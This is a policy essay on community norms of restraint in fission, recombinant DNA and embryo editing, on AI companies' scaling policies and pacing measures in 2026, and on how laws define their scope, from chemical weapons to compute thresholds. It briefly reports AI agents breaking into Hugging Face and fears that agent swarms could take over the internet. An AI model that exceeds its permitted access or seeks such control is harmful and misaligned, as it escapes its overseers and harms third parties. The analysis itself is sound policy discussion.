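The people working on a dangerous capability are usually best placed to guess when it will arrive, and they sometimes stop before any government tells them to. Flu researchers did so in 2012, and biologists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria did so more recently. They were following a community norm, a shared expectation about behavior that a group's members enforce themselves.

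Members of a scientific community can enforce a norm because they depend on one another. A researcher who breaks it may lose colleagues' respect, and with it collaborators and invitations. Journal editors can reject the paper, a funder can withdraw the grant, and a university can dismiss the researcher. Staff at AI companies also have some power, because engineers who dislike what their company is doing can leave for a rival. Funding comes closest to law, because a government agency that pays for most of the work in a field can make a norm a condition of every grant without waiting for a legislature.

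A group can adopt a norm faster than a legislature can pass a law because the people who notice the danger also decide what to do about it. But the norm does little to restrain anyone who doesn't need the group's respect, journals, money or jobs. Suppose someone gains G by violating the norm and loses S if the group finds out, which happens with probability p. The norm deters that person only if p × S is larger than G. If G is 10 and S is 40, the group has to discover more than a quarter of violations. If G is 100 and S is still 40, the norm wouldn't deter that person even if discovery were certain.

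Keeping a secret is harder still, because one defector reveals it to everyone. If five research groups each independently have a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all five do is 77%. With 20 groups, it is 36%.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split when struck by neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, was among the first to understand the danger. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and given his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. A chain reaction is possible only if each split atom releases, on average, more than one new neutron, so that average was the key fact to keep secret.

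On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group, and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission. Joliot-Curie's group still reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing in separate experiments at Columbia University. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back his results. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris, and British physicists offered to help keep papers out of their journals.

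In early April Joliot-Curie answered that he thought his group should publish. This was understandable, because American press reports had already mentioned the neutrons, nobody could promise that every other laboratory would keep quiet, and a group that waited might lose the credit. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The modern figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction.

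By then the Columbia group had also given up and published. Two days after the French estimate appeared, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry that uranium might make an explosive far more powerful than any in use. By the end of the year physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission. Szilard had no funder or editor behind him and could rely only on persuasion, and the people he needed to persuade were competing for one of the greatest discoveries of the century.

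### What the later silence gave away

A second attempt in 1940 did much better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council, an American scientific body, to set up a committee to which journal editors could send sensitive papers. If the committee advised against publication, the journal held the paper and recorded the date it was received. The first papers on plutonium, written in early 1941, were published in 1946 with their original dates. Scientists therefore lost little by waiting, and this answered one of the main French objections. The others no longer applied after the German army occupied Paris. Two of Joliot-Curie's colleagues had fled to Britain and were working for the Allies.

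The physicists' system for withholding papers started too late to stop the *Physical Review* from publishing the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium, in June 1940. British physicists protested. But Szilard had already persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians think Fermi's paper would have corrected the mistake. Others note that German army officials knew purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much.

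When a committee withholds every paper on one topic, it also reveals that the topic matters. In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through recent American journals and found that papers on fission had stopped and that the field's leading physicists were no longer publishing in them. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the subject, so his letter may not have been decisive.

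Hatz reviews how AI researchers have interpreted this history. Katja Grace judged that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, but probably helped later censorship to develop and made physicists think about how others might use their work. Toby Ord was more sceptical. He infers from Soviet spies' infiltration of the wartime bomb project, despite its security, that an AI company could not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it worked on safety. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy damages an organisation's deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. On this evidence, withholding papers can delay some rivals for a while, but probably not a government that has spies.

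### A pause among molecular biologists

Biologists had a much easier task in the 1970s. They had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, making recombinant DNA. They put it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. At a conference in June 1973, several biologists worried that a laboratory might accidentally make a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics.

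In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories included some of the scientists who most wanted to do this work, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

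In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. For two days they disagreed, partly because nobody had data on the risks. Then lawyers explained that a laboratory might have to pay for any injuries it caused, which seems to have made them more willing to agree. They decided to continue most experiments, with stricter precautions for those with greater possible danger, and not to do a few others.

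NIH, which funded much of the research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976, three years after the first warning. That was almost as long as the EU spent on the AI Act. But scientists had stopped the most worrying experiments 13 months after the warning, and NIH wrote its rules during the pause.

### Matching containment to risk

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary tidy laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory, and for an EK3 strain, tests on animals also had to confirm this. Riskier experiments required more containment of both kinds, but scientists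 could partly substitute one kind for the other. Cloning genes from human tissue, for example, required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

The guidelines on recombinant DNA research set some scientists back. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a British military laboratory with P4 (maximum-containment) facilities, where the samples turned out to contain rat DNA. Genentech, a new company in California, made human insulin first by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently. The Harvard team was able and willing to go faster at home, so the guidelines effectively constrained it.

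NIH could also punish people. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his department. Private companies were not formally bound by the guidelines, though most said they followed them.

NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978. Tests had shown that the laboratory strain survived badly in the human gut. In another experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. NIH could loosen the rules fairly easily because they were its own guidelines. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none. If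 it had passed one, it would have had to amend the statute to loosen the rules.

### What the biologists left off the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that scientists kept control of the problem by treating it as one of laboratory safety, which they could solve themselves. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made a similar complaint in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), objecting to the use of Asilomar as a model for later technologies.

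A broader meeting might well have agreed on nothing, since the participants at Asilomar could barely settle the safety questions in four days. Outsiders also had a say afterwards, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and let it resume after a panel of residents had studied it. But leaving out weapons was a serious omission. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat, whose scientists went on to use genetic engineering in weapons work. The norm could not constrain those scientists because they needed neither American grants nor permission to publish.

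### Edited embryos

Forty years later, CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to edit DNA, again raised the question of altering people. A person who grows from an edited embryo can pass the edit to their children. In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired its organising committee. The committee supported laboratory research but concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour.

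In 2015 the organizers of an international summit on human gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing clinically until safety and efficacy issues were resolved and there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. Nobody defined that consensus or said who would measure it. In 2017 a panel of the US academies said that clinical trials of heritable editing might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, cited the panel's report to support his plan to create gene-edited babies.

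In November 2018 a journalist revealed that He Jiankui had edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child followed in 2019. The experiment met hardly any of the panel's conditions. Doctors already had other ways to prevent a father from passing HIV to his child, and the edits did not match the natural mutation that gives resistance. Several American scientists had known something about the plan, and some had objected to him privately, but none had raised a public alarm. Scientists will find it hard to enforce a norm if those who learn of a violation treat it as confidential.

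The punishment came afterwards, mostly from the state. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The prison sentence may have deterred others. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans in 2019 but did not go ahead after his government called them premature.

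Since 2025 several American start-ups, including Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, have pursued embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30 million and says it will do only laboratory research unless the method proves safe. In 2025 three professional societies asked for a ten-year moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos. The companies don't depend on the societies' members for grants or promotion, and investors will eventually want a product. American law is a stronger obstacle, because each year since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for clinical trials with edited embryos. But some countries have no such law, and a company could move its clinic there.

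### A few companies with a great deal to lose

AI companies also have a norm of sorts, but their situation is different from the scientists' in almost every respect.

| | Fission, 1939–40 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Embryo editing since 2015 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | A few leading groups in several countries | Small and close-knit | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | A handful of leading companies |
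| Shared funder | None | NIH, and similar bodies abroad | Partly, but start-ups use private money | None |
| Commercial stakes | Small | Small until about 1976 | Growing | Enormous |
| Can others see a violation? | Yes, if someone publishes | Usually, through colleagues and papers | Often not until a birth | Rarely without people inside |
| Sanctions | Disapproval, then withheld papers | Loss of grants | Dismissal, and prison in China | Lost staff, customers and reputation |

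Anthropic tried to start a norm of restraint in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised that if a model could do certain dangerous things, it would introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it could not do so in time. Other companies quickly imitated the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 that adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the same idea.

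Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed at least some of what the company did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 revision, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how hard it was to stop users from getting help with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers had to build filters, other teams had to run them cheaply, and somebody had to handle complaints from customers the filters blocked by mistake. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have managed this without something like the policy, although he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

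### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version (Anthropic, 2026) cites a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

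The company gave other reasons in a post that accompanied the new policy. Anthropic (2026) had expected its capability thresholds to make it clear to everyone when a model had become dangerous, but models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials did not show that it was high. By the time such a trial ended, stronger models were available. The speed gap exists inside a company as well as between companies and governments. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest security requirements alone, because a report by the research organisation RAND had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

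Karnofsky adds that if reaching a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, a company has a reason not to admit that it has reached it. He expects a long period in which nobody can show convincingly that the risk is either low or high, and fears that outsiders would see a unilateral pause during that time as a false alarm. He does not rule out such a pause in other circumstances. He also says he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is in tension with the company's official explanation.

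The February version kept some conditional promises. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. If its competitors all had strong precautions, it would also delay until its own matched theirs. Game theorists would consider this a sensible way to cooperate with rivals who might cheat. But the first condition will rarely be met when companies' models are only a few months apart, and the second won't be met if even one competitor is careless.

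Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and publishing a report that admits a high risk will not. On balance they still prefer the new policy. The old one had an escape clause in a footnote, broadened in its second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same threshold. They never thought a pause was likely, and they think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would not keep.

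According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR also liked the new risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which one small rationalisation follows another. Any rule that the bound party can rewrite carries this danger, and Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May. Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has kept a promise to pause, but they have much more trouble judging whether its argument that a model is safe was strong enough. The revision therefore probably lowered the chance of catching a violation, which is p in the condition for deterrence.

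### Why companies began to talk about slowing down

The mood changed in the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until companies shared safety standards.

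In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted to slow down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Now researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk, but that some of the necessary coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is presumably part of the difficulty, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

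### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied by January.

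Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

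Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
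|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

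The training delay gains so little because Anthropic postponed one run but continued its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods, so the next model may be better even though its training will start late. The 14-day wait gains more because it recurs with each model, and each delay slows the work on the next. But during each wait, researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

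These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. Both sets of figures rest on the same project's assumptions, so they do not confirm each other. If the figures are roughly right, though, Anthropic's measures fall far short of the year or two that Amodei said would help. At the rate Gould and Bostock estimate, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about six months after every model.

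The six weeks will be useful if Anthropic uses them to make its weights harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Lifland also sees value in practising the 14-day wait. The cost to the company is hard to judge. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not panic, but one day's trading proves little about that cost.

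Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay is real. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. METR's team inside Anthropic could presumably find out, and Amodei had argued in September that such evaluators make promises about pacing verifiable.

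### Race to the top, or just a race?

Amodei argues against stopping altogether in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be made safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

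That is a community norm working through employment, and it is plausible where a few firms compete for the same people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect is usually good but notes that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic's race to lead on safety also makes others race harder on capabilities. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field but adds that a company in second place can still raise others' standards. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first.

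Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown and, if that failed, have research resume as slowly as the race allowed. He thinks getting to very low risk would require many years of slowdown, far more than the United States could take alone given its lead over China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop.

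Other critics doubt the company's sincerity. On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), whose signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates. The signatories include people who want AI development to stop, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and people who are known for wanting it to go faster, such as Guillaume Verdon.

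The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is partly fair, because the company did drop the most demanding one. The statement's word "quietly" poorly describes the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The charge of racing is harder to settle. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead, but any of its rivals could make the same argument, and none would stop if they all acted on it.

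The statement did not prevent a record share sale, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it influenced the training delay. Damage to its reputation does little to restrain a company that investors, customers and engineers still want to deal with. In 1976 NIH could strengthen a similar norm by making it a condition of every grant, but AI companies have no common funder. Only governments could now bind all of them at once, and Amodei, Lifland and the 1,200 employees have all asked for government help in slowing down.

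## Rules that stay valid as the technology changes

A law that binds every AI company has to define which models it covers, and the companies will probably be selling different ones by the time it applies. Legislators can draw the boundary in roughly three ways. A list rule names the items, such as heroin or one particular model. A class rule covers everything that shares a feature, such as a chemical structure or an amount of training compute. A purpose or effect rule covers things based on their intended use or their effects, regardless of what they are made of.

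Chemistry is a good place to test them, because a chemist can alter a molecule much faster than a parliament can alter a law.

| Rule | Certainty | Enforcement | Overreach | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | High | A laboratory identifies the substance | Small | Change the molecule slightly |
| Class | Fairly high | A chemist compares the structure with the definition | Covers harmless and useful members too | Use a different class |
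| Purpose or effect | Low in borderline cases | Officials have to prove intent or effect | Depends on how people interpret it | Claim a permitted purpose |

### Weapons defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Article II treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts the same chlorine into shells has a chemical weapon. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, the agency that carries out the treaty, calls this the general purpose criterion and explains that it applies even to chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists.

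The treaty does have lists, called schedules, but they serve a different function. They tell states what to declare and inspectors what to check.

The Novichok nerve agents show why a treaty might need both a general purpose criterion and lists of specific chemicals. Soviet chemists developed them from the 1970s. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), did not ask to list them because that could have exposed intelligence sources and told other countries what to make. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. The general purpose criterion already made the weapon illegal. Adding Novichoks to the lists took until June 2020, partly because Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, objected to the first proposal and made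 its own.

Now that the new chemicals are listed, states have to declare facilities that handle them, report every year on past and planned work, give notice of transfers and admit inspectors, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). But they don't have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after the attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

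The lists were also still incomplete. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that members had added two large families of Novichoks but only one compound from a third, and left out a fourth. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, apparently with an unlisted Novichok. The purpose rule covered that compound anyway, but it did not prevent either attack.

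A purpose rule is hardest to enforce when the chemical has ordinary uses. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* explains that Syria did not have to declare its chlorine when it joined the treaty. Allegations that someone was using chlorine as a weapon followed in 2014. The permitted purposes can also be vague. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by pumping in an aerosol that contained relatives of fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. It was unclear whether this counted as law enforcement, which the treaty permits. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* urged governments to stop work on such weapons until treaty members settled the question. In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, the members voted that using these chemicals as aerosols is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

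### Fentanyl and its relatives

Drug laws mostly name compounds, and chemists keep making new ones. The UN's drugs office, UNODC, has recorded 1,444 new psychoactive substances. Fentanyl, a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, has many possible variants. American prosecutors could prosecute cases involving an unlisted variant under a 1986 law, but each time they had to prove that its structure and effect were substantially similar to those of a listed drug. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) that this took several expert witnesses and that officials worried two juries could disagree about the same substance.

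In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily banned a class of fentanyl-related substances. The ban covers any substance not already controlled that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change. Thousands of chemicals fit that definition, including some that nobody has made. China began controlling a slightly broader class in May 2019, and Congress made the American ban permanent in July 2025.

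| What GAO counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US police reports of fentanyl variants not listed by name | 7,058 (2016–17) | 787 (2018–19) |
| The same, with 11 variants that the DEA had just listed by name added back | 7,058 | 5,852 |
| US border seizures of fentanyl and its variants coming from China | 352 (fiscal year 2018) | 10 (October 2019 to July 2020) |
| The same, coming from Mexico | 220 | 669 |

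The first row shows a fall of 89%, mostly because 11 variants were moved into another category. With those added back, the fall is about 17%. Law-enforcement officials gave the class rule some of the credit for the decline, but GAO did not try to determine the cause, and two years of data are too few to separate the effects of the American and Chinese orders.

The fall in seizures from China is much clearer, but supply moved to Mexico, where criminal groups were making fentanyl from imported ingredients. Controls on ingredients have the same weakness as other lists. China Daily reports that producers changed their methods after the UN and China listed two of the main ingredients in 2017. Since November 2025, China has restricted exports of 16 more to North America, according to Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026).

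Overdose deaths rose steeply while the class rule was in force, as critics such as Human Rights Watch (2021) point out, but deaths are a poor test of the rule because the class excludes fentanyl itself, which doctors still prescribe. GAO cites a study in which deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while those involving its variants fell. The rule may have made variants less attractive without doing much to reduce opioid use.

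### Opioids outside the class

A rule about fentanyl's structure does not cover opioids with quite different structures. The nitazenes were the first of these to appear. By mid-2025 the UN had recorded 30 nitazenes and placed ten under international control (UNODC, 2025). Britain banned them as a class in January 2025 and China did so in July, according to another UNODC notice (2025).

The orphines came next. *Cychlorphine* (Kusko and Aldy, 2026) describes one that emerged in the United States in late 2025 and had reached at least ten states by August 2026. It is probably at least as potent as fentanyl, and neither hospital urine tests nor the test strips that drug users rely on detect it. *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) reports hundreds of deaths in the United States and Europe from the newest synthetic opioids. China banned all orphines from 1 October 2026.

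David Zhu, who studies the drug supply at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that banning one substance causes newer ones to spread (described in Green, 2026, *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*). The order of events is consistent with his claim, but smugglers also have a reason to prefer stronger drugs regardless of which drugs are banned, because smaller packages are easier to hide.

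An effect rule could cover all three groups at once. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes a 2019 bill that would have banned drugs according to how they act on the body's main opioid receptor. Chemists could not have avoided the ban by changing a drug's structure alone. But each new molecule would have needed testing, and medicines such as morphine, which acts on the same receptor, would have needed exceptions.

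Structure is a cheaper but less accurate test. Small changes to an opioid can make it far stronger or remove its effect entirely, and naloxone, which reverses overdoses, has a chemical structure much like heroin's. The class therefore probably includes harmless substances and possibly useful medicines. The 2025 law made research on banned drugs easier but has no fast procedure for removing a substance that turns out to be safe.

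### How a compute threshold works

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used a list rule, which needs a new order for each new model. The EU and California use a class rule based on training compute instead. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, since each parameter takes about six arithmetic operations for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

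6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but well under half of California's 10²⁶. If an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 would reach the EU's threshold in about a month and California's in about ten months.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
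| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that also earn over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No |
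| Who can change the threshold? | The Commission, unless Parliament or national governments object | The legislature |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Compute is easy to define but only a rough guide to danger. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) criticise two earlier state bills for using compute thresholds, because a threshold meant for a few extreme models will eventually cover ordinary ones. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. Efficiency gains also let increasingly capable models stay below a threshold that nobody updates.

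A different problem is that computing used for reasoning at run time doesn't count towards either threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer and 4 × 10¹⁶ if it reasons for 50,000 tokens first. The second answer takes about a hundred times as much computing and may be much better.

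Software around the model has a similar effect. A developer can give a model a web browser, a memory and several copies of itself to check its work without changing any of its parameters. Later training is less of a loophole, because California's law expressly counts reinforcement learning, and the Commission's guidelines count computing that contributes to a model's abilities, such as generating artificial training data.

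Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as a first filter. Regulators should use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, then choose safeguards based on what they find. That seems the right use for a measure that is easy to obtain but imprecise. If compute is only a first filter, California's law has a real weakness, because it provides no way to add a model below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model based on its test results, its number of users and other evidence.

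### The code of practice and the first deadlines

The EU fills in the details through a code of practice, published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models, and a third, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable ones. Signatories to that chapter have to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also have to test models with the kinds of tools and run-time computing that users might add, so the tests cover much of what the threshold leaves out.

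Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

The duties on new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its full powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use them against a large company. The rules for high-risk systems do not constrain anyone yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready.

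California's duties on developers began in January 2026, and some apply only to narrowly defined effects. A developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and has to report a model's deception if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the first condition would not have covered what was probably the year's clearest warning. The second might have, if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself.

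### Who gets to update the rule

A legislature can let an agency update its rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This process resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustments and is far quicker than passing another law.

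Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), written just after the final negotiations, favoured giving the Commission wide powers of this kind. It conceded that they could weaken democratic control but noted that Parliament and the governments can still block a delegated act or revoke the power. The final Act gave the Commission narrower powers over high-risk systems, allowing it to add new uses within eight listed areas, such as employment and policing, but not to add new areas.

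California left changes to the law's definitions to elected politicians. From 2027 a state agency will review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which the legislature can ignore. This gives voters more control over the rule but brings back the delay of waiting for the legislature to decide.

Dickinson and Frazier suggest three other devices for lawmakers who insist on legislating. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition is met, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it. A required review checks whether the law worked. The Commission at first wanted something close to a sunrise clause for high-risk systems, in which duties would start once the standards were ready, but Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates.

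The DEA's class order on fentanyl analogues, which was meant to last two years, is a fair test of expiry dates. Congress extended it several times (Congressional Research Service, *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*, 2025). The first extension also ordered the GAO study, so the deadline did produce evidence. But by March 2021 health officials had not finished their scientific evaluation of the class, and they doubted that anyone could because it contained so many substances. Congress eventually made the ban permanent while many of the effects were still unknown.

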